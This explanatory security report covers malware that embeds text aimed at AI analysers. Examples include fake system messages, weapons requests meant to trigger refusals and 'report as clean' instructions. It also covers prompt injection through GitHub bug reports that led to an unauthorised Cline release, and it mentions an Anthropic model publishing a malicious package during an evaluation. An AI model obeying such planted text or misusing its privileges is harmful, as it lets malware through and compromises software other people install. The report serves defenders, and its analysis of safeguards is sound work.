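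Gaslight contains 38 fake system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes of text. They report expired credentials, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures, and some falsely warn of security flaws. Gaslight's author imitated the markers that often separate a file's contents from the operator's instructions, so a model might mistake the messages for real reports from the analysis software. SentinelLABS thinks the author wanted the model to give up, cut its report short or refuse to continue.

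A model cannot measure the computer's memory or check whether its own session has expired, but the harness around it can. An operator can therefore ignore any technical failure that only the model reports. If the model writes that the disk is full but the harness finds plenty of space, the claim probably came from the sample.

SentinelLABS does not name any product that the messages stopped. No static engine on VirusTotal had flagged the program as of 23 June, but that is poor evidence that the messages worked, because conventional antivirus engines do not follow written messages. Apple's built-in scanner did recognise the file by its *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. A scanner comparing hashes does not follow instructions in the file, but changing a single character of the file changes its hash.

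### Requests that a model will refuse

The security company ESET found a simpler trick in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs other malware, and one of its comments is a request for help making a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and believes the group expected a model to refuse the request and stop before it reached the harmful part of the script.

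Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reports that the group usually targets transport and energy organisations. ESET infers from the comment that the group expected its target to use AI in its defences. This inference is reasonable because the group's malware checked for programs that analysts use, such as the network recorder Wireshark, in other recent attacks. But a comment is easy to add, and the group may have included it without knowing anything about this target's defences.

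Similar text had already appeared in a much larger campaign. On 8 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of several biology packages on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. The malware, called Hades, steals passwords and access keys from software developers. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a long comment at the top of the malware's main file, containing fake system instructions and material meant to make a language model refuse to analyze the file. According to Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), the material concerned nuclear and biological weapons.

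The security company StepSecurity (2026) instead describes the text as an instruction to ignore the code and report the package as clean. Both companies list the same version of one package, ensmallen, so the comment probably contained both kinds of text. A model that did not follow the instruction might still have refused to continue because of the weapons material.

Other malware writers have tried different ways to stop a model. SentinelLABS mentions that leaked code from Shai-Hulud, a related malware family, contains a string intended to stop Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from analysing it. ESET describes an npm package that repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before its harmful script, apparently to fill the model's context window.

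### Has any of this worked?

These reports are good evidence of what the malware authors intended, because a request for weapons advice has no other obvious purpose in a script that installs malware. They are much weaker evidence that the text worked, since none of them names a product it defeated.

At least some defenders caught Hades quickly. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) says the company quarantined all six packages within 30 minutes of publication. The attackers had uploaded them with an unusual tool, which was suspicious regardless of what the files contained. Plushcap's *Shai-Hulud Descends to Hades*, which summarizes an earlier Socket report, credits Socket's AI detection system with finding 37 malicious files from the same campaign, though those files may not have contained the comment.

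Socket thinks the comment could cause refusals or confusion in "weak pipelines" that give a model the start of a file without marking it as untrusted. It adds that conventional checks, such as searches for known patterns, still work.

The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because companies write reports about malware they managed to analyse. If a refusal had caused a scanner to let a file through, the file might never have reached anyone who could write about it. Researchers could find out more by giving several models the same malware with and without the text and counting how often they fail to answer.

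Cloudflare's experiment with false safety notices comes closest to such a test. With 1,000 or more notices, two of the three frontier models sometimes returned garbled text or refusals instead of a verdict, probably as a side effect of the repetition.

Cloudflare left malformed answers out of at least some of its detection rates, which could make a real system look safer than it is. For example, frontier model 1's rate rose from 67% to 76% with 1,000 notices. Suppose the model always gave a valid answer when there were no notices, the 76% covers only valid answers, and the system releases any script without a valid verdict. If more than about 12% of the answers were malformed at 1,000 notices, the system would have blocked fewer scripts than it did with no notices.

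### When no answer counts as clean

Text that stops the model helps an attacker only if the surrounding software handles the missing answer badly. A simple program for checking files might work like this:

```
answer = ask the model about the file
if answer is "malicious":
    block the file
otherwise:
    release the file
```

The last line covers every refusal, timeout and garbled reply, as well as files that the model called benign. An attacker can therefore get malware past this program by preventing a usable answer, without getting the model to call it benign.

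A safer program releases a file only after it receives a complete, valid benign verdict, and sends everything else for another check. ESET recommends further checks when there is no output, and advises against letting one model alone decide that code is safe.

This has a drawback, because models also fail on legitimate files. If a company scans a million files a day and the model gives no verdict on 1% of them, 10,000 files a day need another check. Blocking them all would disrupt ordinary work, and specialists could not review so many by hand. ESET also warns that attackers could gain time by pushing an AI agent towards steps that need human review.

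A refusal can still help with triage. A request for weapons advice in a file, like an instruction to an AI system, is a good reason to examine the file more closely, though it doesn't prove malice.

The operator could also remove the comments and ask the model again. That would eliminate GuardBreaker's request and the Hades text, but not Gaslight's messages, which are stored as data in a compiled program. Trying a different model may help with some refusals, but many models are likely to refuse a request as blatant as GuardBreaker's.

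Truncated files are harder to handle because the answer can look complete. A model that receives only the first tenth of a file can return a valid verdict of "benign", with no sign that the rest was missing. The software that prepares the file therefore has to record how much of it the model received. If the missing part might contain harmful code, the file still needs another check.

### Safety refusals that a third party can trigger

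Developers train models to refuse some requests, and rightly so for requests such as help making a nuclear weapon, so that people cannot use them to cause serious harm. But the analyst who submits UAC-0099's script only wants to know what the script does.

Anyone who can put text in a file can stop a model from analysing it if the model refuses whenever dangerous text appears in its input. But if the model never refuses because of text in a file, a user can hide a real request in a file and ask the model to answer it. The model often cannot determine who wrote the file or why the user submitted it.

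A model can handle GuardBreaker without giving anyone information about weapons. The analyst doesn't need an answer to the weapons question, so the model can report that the script contains an irrelevant request and explain that the script downloads malware. Developers can train models to consider what their answer would reveal instead of refusing because of a topic in the input. This won't help if a separate safety filter blocks the input before the model can respond.

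The conflict is harder to avoid when the analysis itself is dangerous. A detailed explanation of how malware steals passwords helps a defender remove it, but could also help someone write a new version. A developer could offer vetted security companies a model that refuses less often. This would solve much of the analysts' problem, but the model would also be more useful to an attacker who gained access to it.

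### How reading turns into running

The second danger arises when a model can act as well as answer. Microsoft (2026) describes how this happens with AI tools that review code on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. When someone proposes a change, software automatically puts the new code, the change's title and description, and any comments into a model's prompt. Some of this text may come from a stranger. The model's harness can open files and execute commands at the model's request, often on a server that holds passwords and access keys. If the model obeys an instruction in the proposed change, the harness may carry it out with the project's privileges.

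Installing a package can also run scripts that its author included, so an agent that installs a suspicious package to examine it may already have run the malware.

Even opening a link is risky. An agent that read the toy program's last two lines might fetch the text from the author's server to complete its report. Downloading the text does not run it, but the author could learn from the request that someone is investigating. The text would also enter the model's context window and could contain new instructions.

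| What the model can do | What text in a sample could cause |
|---|---|
| Write an answer | A false report, or none |
| Open links | Contact with the author's server, and more text from the author |
| Install packages | Code running during installation |
| Run commands | Any action that the agent's account permits |
| Run commands where publishing credentials are available | Malicious changes to software that other people install |

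ESET notes that attackers might also hijack an agent's calls to other programs, such as unpackers. An agent may need these programs to analyse a file at all, so removing them would make the agent less useful.

### How a bug report led to an unauthorised release

Cline is an AI coding tool whose developers used an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Khan (2026) reported in *Clinejection* that from 21 December 2025 to 9 February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account could exploit this agent by putting instructions in a bug report. The agent had broad privileges, and an attacker could use it to tamper with stored files that Cline's release process reused, then steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

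Khan tested the attack on a copy of the project. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), his last private warning, on 7 February, went unanswered. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline's developers removed the vulnerable agent about 30 minutes later.

On 17 February, someone used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. The version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts downloads at about 4,000.

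The security researcher Henrik Plate rated the impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). But the same access would have let the attacker distribute malware that steals passwords.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the attacker exploited the flaw that Khan had described. This is probably right, because the timeline also lists test reports from a suspicious account in late January, while the agent was still running. But it is less certain than some headlines suggest. The title of one report in the AI Incident Database (2026) describes the attack on Cline's stored files only as "suspected".

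Cline later revoked the stolen credential and switched to short-lived credentials for publishing, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Removing the agent by 9 February had not been enough, because the credential still worked eight days later.

Short-lived credentials give a thief much less time, but they don't protect a release server that is already running malicious code. StepSecurity found that the Hades malware can request new publishing credentials when it runs on such a server. The stronger protection is to keep an agent that reads strangers' text out of the release process entirely, since sorting bug reports doesn't require the ability to publish software.

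Google made the same mistake as Cline's developers. The security company Aikido found it in the project for Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, and Google fixed it within four days of receiving the report.

### When opening a folder is enough

Some malware runs through a coding agent without deceiving its model. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) examined the source code of one example, which appeared on GitHub in May 2026. The malware uses stolen credentials to add settings files to other people's projects. One file makes the code editor VS Code run the malware when a developer opens the project's folder. Another makes the coding agent Claude Code run it at the start of a session.

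Claude Code's ordinary software follows these settings, so the malware can run before the model reads anything. Even a model that recognised every malicious instruction could not prevent this. An analyst who opened a suspicious project in a coding agent only to ask what the code does could infect the computer before asking.

Zscaler (2026) reports that a wave of attacks on 5 June 2026 relied on settings files and contributed to 73 Microsoft projects being disabled on GitHub.

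Automated scanners can also run hostile code. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious package on PyPI during a security evaluation. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the package ran on 15 real systems within an hour, including a security company's malware scanner. That scanner may run suspicious packages as part of its normal work, but if so, it needs the same isolation as any other sandbox.

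### Why a model without tools is safer

If an analyst pastes a sample into a chat with a model that has no tools, the worst direct result is false or missing text in the model's answer. The model cannot install anything, contact the sample author's server or publish a new version of someone's software. If Cline had used such a model, the model could have mislabeled a hostile bug report, but it could not have tampered with the release process.

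False text can still cause harm if a program or an analyst acts on it. If a program automatically releases every file the model calls benign, the model's verdict determines which files are released, even though the model has no tools of its own. Similarly, if the model's report recommends a command that came from the malware's author, and the analyst runs it without checking, the author's command is executed even though the model has no shell.

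## Using reading and running together

A language model without tools can read a sample and list what the code might do and under which conditions. An operator or ordinary software then sets up a sandbox run for each condition. Everything in the model's report remains a prediction until the sandbox records it, however confidently it is worded.

### From a condition to a test

A model that reads the toy program should find the test for the year 2030. The operator can then run the program once with the clock set to 31 December 2029 and once with it set to 1 January 2030. If ALARM appears only in the second run, the runs confirm both the effect and the condition that triggers it.

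The operator should test every condition the model lists, including any it labels impossible. If the model got the loop's total wrong, it might report that the ALARM line is unreachable. Doing the 2030 run anyway would reveal the mistake.

Changing the clock can interfere with other behaviour. With the clock set to 2030, the server's security certificate may appear expired, so the download might fail. The operator therefore needs to run the code again with the real date and internet access. The model can then read the text the server sent.

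| Claim about the toy program | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| It prints ALARM in 2030 | Run with the clock set forward | Observed |
| It prints ALARM in 2035 | The code | Predicted |
| It runs text from the author's server | Run with internet access | Observed |
| Next month's text will be harmless | None | Unknown |

A run that doesn't show the predicted effect is harder to interpret. The model may have been wrong, but the program may also have needed a second condition, recognised the sandbox or run out of time.

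*A Large Language Model Approach to Generating Bypass Rules for Malware Evasion* (Sui, Noureddine and colleagues, 2026) describes ABLE, a system that automates this division of labour for malware that quits early in a sandbox. ABLE gives a language model the instruction trace of a run that ended too soon. The model proposes which check stopped the program and writes a rule telling CAPE's debugger which instruction to skip or change. ABLE then runs the sample again with the rule. If the program crashes or does nothing new, the model gets a description of the failure and can try twice more.

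One of their examples is StealC, a program that steals data. The version they examined stops if the date is later than 2 April 2023, so an analyst who ran it after that would not see it contact its server. A model given the trace suggested several ways past the check. Some worked, but others contained errors or crashed the program.

ABLE counts a success only if the rule matched the running program and the sandbox recorded at least one type of behaviour that had not appeared without the rule. It succeeded on 264 of 334 samples (79%) that other tools had marked as evasive. That figure pools results from four small open models, each with four different prompts, and the best single combination of model and prompt succeeded on only 27.5%.

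The 79% may also be somewhat too high. ABLE compared the new runs with the most active of at least four ordinary runs, and malware often behaves differently from one run to the next. With about 41 runs per sample on average, some of the new behaviour may have appeared by chance. That many runs would also take more than two hours per sample if each lasted the maximum of 200 seconds.

Skipping a check shows what the program can do after the check, but not which real machines would pass it. Setting the clock back to March 2023 would be a cleaner test for StealC, because it leaves the program unchanged.

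A model can also help when a sample's server has gone offline. Hasui, Matsugaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis*, worked with Mirai, which takes over devices such as cameras and routers and uses them to flood targets with traffic. Mirai does little without commands from its server. The researchers had a model read the decompiled program, describe how it communicates with the server, and then write a replacement server that sends the right commands. They ran Mirai on a closed network of three virtual machines: the infected machine, the replacement server and a target that recorded the attack.

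The model extracted all 20 details that the researchers checked, and the replacement server fully reproduced seven of Mirai's ten attacks. Mirai's source code has been public since 2016, so the model had probably seen it in training. To address this, the researchers changed some values in the code, and the model reported the new values correctly. This suggests that it read those values rather than recalling them, but most of the code was unchanged, so its familiarity with Mirai may still have helped.

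This method, like Moser and colleagues' search for hidden branches, works only if the file already contains the code for each command, so it would not help with the toy program's download.

### Safeguards for the model that reads

The sample's author can still influence the reading half of this arrangement. Operators have several safeguards, and each leaves a gap.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it does not prevent |
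|---|---|---|
| Mark the sample's text as data | The model obeying instructions in the file | The model believing false descriptions |
| Remove comments | False or hostile comments affecting the verdict | Misleading names, printed messages and other strings |
| Run the analyser in isolation with few tools | Damage to other systems | A wrong verdict |
| Send refusals and missing answers to a person | Release of a file that nobody has judged | A valid but wrong answer |
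| Tie each claim to a checkable fact | Invented evidence | Misread or omitted evidence |

Marking text as data works better for some models than for others. In the MARS tests, Choi marked all text from the samples as untrusted and told the models not to follow instructions in it. Choi then added instruction-like text to the evidence about malicious files. When three models gave verdicts directly, their combined recall did not clearly change. When they listed claims about each file instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 28 of the 44 alerts it had raised without the added text, Gemma4-31B lost 5 of 75, and GLM-5.2 lost none of 64. Gemini's claims also varied between identical runs, but probably not enough to explain the loss.

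In tests on vulnerability-finding tools, Choi and colleagues found that telling a model to distrust comments helped little. A separate pass over the code without comments helped some tools, but filtering out comments that could not be confirmed from the code worked best.

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026), the study of false comments described earlier, tested four automated defences. Removing all comments made weaker models miss more vulnerabilities, because the comments had contained useful context. The most effective defence was to give the model the findings of a conventional static-analysis tool to check. With those findings, the models detected 96.9% of the vulnerabilities, including 47% of those they had missed before.

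According to IT Brief Australia, Cloudflare's experiment also suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones and asking narrower questions, such as whether a script matches a particular kind of abuse. Neutral names have the same drawback as missing comments, since Lam and colleagues found that models became less accurate without informative names. A narrow question makes the model less likely to rely on how the file describes its purpose, but the model may overlook kinds of abuse that the question doesn't cover.

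Isolation is harder when the model proposes runs. The safest arrangement is for the model to write a request, such as "set the year to 2030", which ordinary software checks against a short list of permitted settings. The model then needs no command line, passwords or internet connection of its own. Text in the sample might still lead it to request useless runs, but that wastes only machine time.

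When a model refuses to answer or reports a technical failure, as GuardBreaker and Gaslight were presumably designed to make it do, the operator can run the file in a sandbox before sending it to a person. If the sandbox recorded the file stealing passwords, that would show that it is malicious. A person would still have to look at the file after a clean run, which wouldn't prove it safe.

Ordinary software can check some of a model's claims. If the model reports that a program contacts a certain address, the software can look for that address in the file or the sandbox's record. This check would have caught many of the findings that GPT-3.5 invented about nearly empty files. But it can't show whether the model's description of a real function is correct, and a model that wrongly labels a file benign can cite ten harmless functions that are in the file.

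### The sandbox's record also contains the author's text

Operators sometimes give a model the sandbox's report to read, either instead of the code or along with it. The report can still contain misleading text, because the program's author chooses the names of the files the program creates, the messages it prints, the commands it runs and the web addresses it visits. The report may include any of these, as well as anything the author's server sends.

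When a sandbox log records that a program created a file, the creation is an observed event, but the program's author chose the file's name. A file called "backup log" is not evidence that the program makes backups. The operator can keep the two apart by recording the type of event in one field and the author's text in another, marked as untrusted. Fixed rules can then check for events such as a program reading saved passwords and contacting an unknown server, without a model.

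The record also has to show what the sandbox failed to observe. Otherwise a model might conclude from an empty list of network connections that the program made none. In MARS, the evidence given to the model distinguishes a successful run from one that crashed, timed out or had no working monitor.

In MARS, Choi gave Gemini 2.5 Flash static evidence and decompiled code for 20 files, with and without the sandbox record of a 60-second run. When the model made its claims in a single pass, adding the record raised the number of malicious Windows files it flagged from five of seven to all seven, but lowered the number of malicious Linux files it flagged from six of seven to five. The sample is far too small to show whether the records help.

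### Scoring a model's claims by rule

MARS was designed to separate what a model finds in a file from the verdict. The model doesn't label the file itself. It makes a list of claims, such as that the program contains a suspicious command. It assigns each claim to one of 11 categories and gives it a severity from 1 to 5. Fixed rules then calculate a score:

score = sum over all claims of (category weight × severity multiplier)

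The multiplier rises from 0.55 for severity 1 to 1.5 for severity 5. The weights reflect how worrying each category is. For example, suspicious use of system functions has a weight of 2.2, a network address 1.0, and signs that a file is benign −1.5. Files that score below a threshold count as benign, those at or above twice the threshold as malicious, and those in between as suspicious. Choi chose a different threshold for each model using 197 separate files.

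Suppose a model made three claims about a compiled version of the toy program:

| Claim | Weight | Severity and multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs downloaded text | 1.8 | 4 (1.25) | 2.25 |
| Contains a server address | 1.0 | 3 (1.0) | 1.00 |
| Prints ALARM after a date check | 1.0 | 2 (0.75) | 0.75 |
| Total | | | 4.00 |

The program's score of 4 would make it suspicious under GLM-5.2's threshold of 3.025, malicious under Qwen3.5-397B's 1.75, and benign under Gemini 2.5 Flash's 6.1. The thresholds differ because the models make different claims about the same files.

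Choi gave each model the same evidence twice, once to produce claims and once to give a verdict directly. The table shows the percentage of correct results on files for which both methods produced a usable answer. For malware, either "suspicious" or "malicious" counts as correct.

| Model | Direct verdict | Claims scored by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.7 | 90.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 96.8 | 85.3 |
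| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 73.1 |
| Gemma4-31B | 90.9 | 85.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 89.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.7 | 71.5 |

Direct verdicts were more accurate for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. They were still more accurate when Choi used the correct answers to choose the best possible thresholds, so the thresholds were not the main problem. The rules probably lose information because they use only a claim's category and severity and ignore its content. Different categories or weights might work better.

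Removing the fields that conventional detection rules rely on also lowered recall more for scored claims (29.2 points) than for direct verdicts (10 points). The fixed rules always give the same score to the same claims, but they did not make the system more consistent, because the models produced different claims each time they read a file.

The operator gets a verdict that anyone can recalculate. Choi reproduced all 9,456 recorded verdicts from the stored claims, including 2,366 from two models that their provider had since withdrawn. If an operator decides a scoring weight is wrong, the software can rescore every old file without calling a model. The weights matter a great deal, because MARS's usual scoring rules and the ones in this experiment gave the same label only 49.5% of the time.

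Nobody checked whether the claims were true. MARS links its verdict to the claims, but an operator still has to verify that the file supports them. In an optional second pass, a model marks each claim as supported or unsupported, but Choi notes that the errors of the two passes may be correlated because both passes use the same kind of model and much of the same evidence. A sandbox run would be a more independent check, at least for claims about effects that it can record.

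### Testing add-ons for coding agents

A *skill* is an add-on for a coding agent, containing written instructions and often scripts. The agent follows the instructions and runs the scripts with its own privileges, so a malicious skill can steal whatever the agent can read. Many companies and programmers offer scanners that read a skill before someone installs it.

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares reading skills with running them. Its auditor installs a skill in a sandbox, has a real coding agent use it, and monitors what happens at the operating-system level. It does not use the agent's opinion of the skill.

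The auditor's main difficulty is that stolen data may pass through a language model, and no existing monitor can follow data inside one. Ji and colleagues solved this by never giving the agent the real data:

1. When the agent or a script tries to read a sensitive file, such as one containing access keys, the sandbox returns a unique marker instead of the contents.
2. If the marker later appears in something the agent writes or sends, the auditor can tell which file it came from.
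3. A script could compress or encrypt the marker so that it was no longer recognisable. The auditor therefore also records which programs read and write which files. Once a program has read marked data, everything it writes afterwards counts as marked.
4. If marked data goes to an internet address that is not on an approved list, the auditor reports a theft.

A second rule reports skills that write outside approved folders or install programs from untrusted sources.

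In one benchmark, the auditor detected 97% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of benign tests. Without the tracking, it still detected 96% of attacks but flagged 16% of benign tests, because ordinary skills also read sensitive files and use the internet. The auditor detected 87% of real-world malicious skills. After the researchers disguised those skills, its detection rate hardly changed, while the best static scanner's rate fell from 99% to 10%.

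This is strong evidence that running a skill can reveal attacks that reading misses, but the comparison favours the auditor because Ji and colleagues built both the auditor and the disguises, and tuned one disguise against the scanner in the comparison. The auditor still caught 89% of attacks that used a disguise other researchers had developed.

For undisguised real-world skills, reading did at least as well. The static scanner caught 99% of them and the auditor 88%. The same agent caught 84% when simply asked whether each skill was malicious.

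The real-world figure also excludes 81 of the 703 malicious skills in the collection, because their harmful effects could not be reproduced in a single Linux sandbox. If the auditor had missed all of them, its detection rate would have been about 77%. The false-positive rate is uncertain too, since it comes from only three false alarms in 150 tests of 50 skills.

As with any sandbox, the auditor can miss harmful behavior that isn't triggered during the run. Most of its misses on real-world skills occurred because the agent read the harmful instructions but didn't follow them. In other cases, the skill needed a server or account that the sandbox lacked. Ji and colleagues point out that a skill could also ask the agent to work out whether it is in a sandbox, so its author may not have to write code for the check.

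Running is also slower. The auditor took 153 seconds per skill and the static scanner took 21. For a marketplace with 40,000 skills, that is about 71 days on one machine instead of 10. Ji and colleagues recommend static scanning as a fast first filter and running as the real test. This is sensible if the filter only removes obviously malicious skills. If the operator runs only the skills the scanner flags, the disguised ones will never reach the sandbox.

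### How much does a second check add?

Suppose 1% of files are malicious. A model that reads them misses 10% of the malware and flags 2% of benign files. A sandbox misses 30% of the malware and flags 1% of benign files. The operator releases only files that pass both checks.

The result depends on how often the sandbox also misses the malware that the model missed. Call this share *q*. Among the files that pass both checks, the malicious share is

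(0.01 × 0.10 × q) / (0.01 × 0.10 × q + 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99)

The last three numbers are the share of files that are benign and the shares of these that pass each check, assuming that false alarms are independent. If the misses are independent too, *q* is 30%, the sandbox's ordinary miss rate. If every sample that fools the model also hides from the sandbox, *q* is 100%. For a million files, the results are:

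| Files released after | Malicious | Benign | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| Running only | 3,000 | 980,100 | 0.31% |
| Reading only | 1,000 | 970,200 | 0.10% |
| Both, with independent misses | 300 | 960,498 | 0.03% |
| Both, when the sandbox misses everything the model missed | 1,000 | 960,498 | 0.10% |

In the last case the sandbox catches no malware that the model hadn't already caught. It only adds 9,702 false alarms.

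Combining the checks this way also produces many false alarms. In the independent case, 39,202 files fail at least one check, and about three quarters of them are benign because malware is rare, which is also why most of a single detector's alerts are false. Blocking only files that fail both checks would reduce the false alarms from 29,502 to 198, but 3,700 malicious files would get through instead of 300.

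A company could estimate *q* by running malware that its model had called benign. But the estimate would come from old samples, and a malware author who knows about both checks has an incentive to raise *q*, because a program must pass both to get through. Such an author can test versions of a program against a similar model and a similar sandbox, then release one that passes both. The malware that the company then receives is no longer a random sample of all malware.

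The malware author's job is harder than this suggests, because evading one check can make the program easier for the other to catch. A program usually needs a trigger to hide from a sandbox, and a model may detect that trigger in the code. The author can pack the program to hide it from the model, but it will then unpack itself in the sandbox. For malware that uses only one of these tricks, *q* may be well below 30%.

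The operator can also raise *q* by accident. If the sandbox tests only the conditions that the model proposes, a model that misses the toy program's date check won't propose changing the clock, and the sandbox will miss ALARM as well. The operator can reduce this risk by always doing some standard runs that don't depend on the model, including a few with the clock set years ahead.

An author can hide code from both checks at once by encrypting it so that only the victim's machine can decrypt it, or by keeping it on a server until later.
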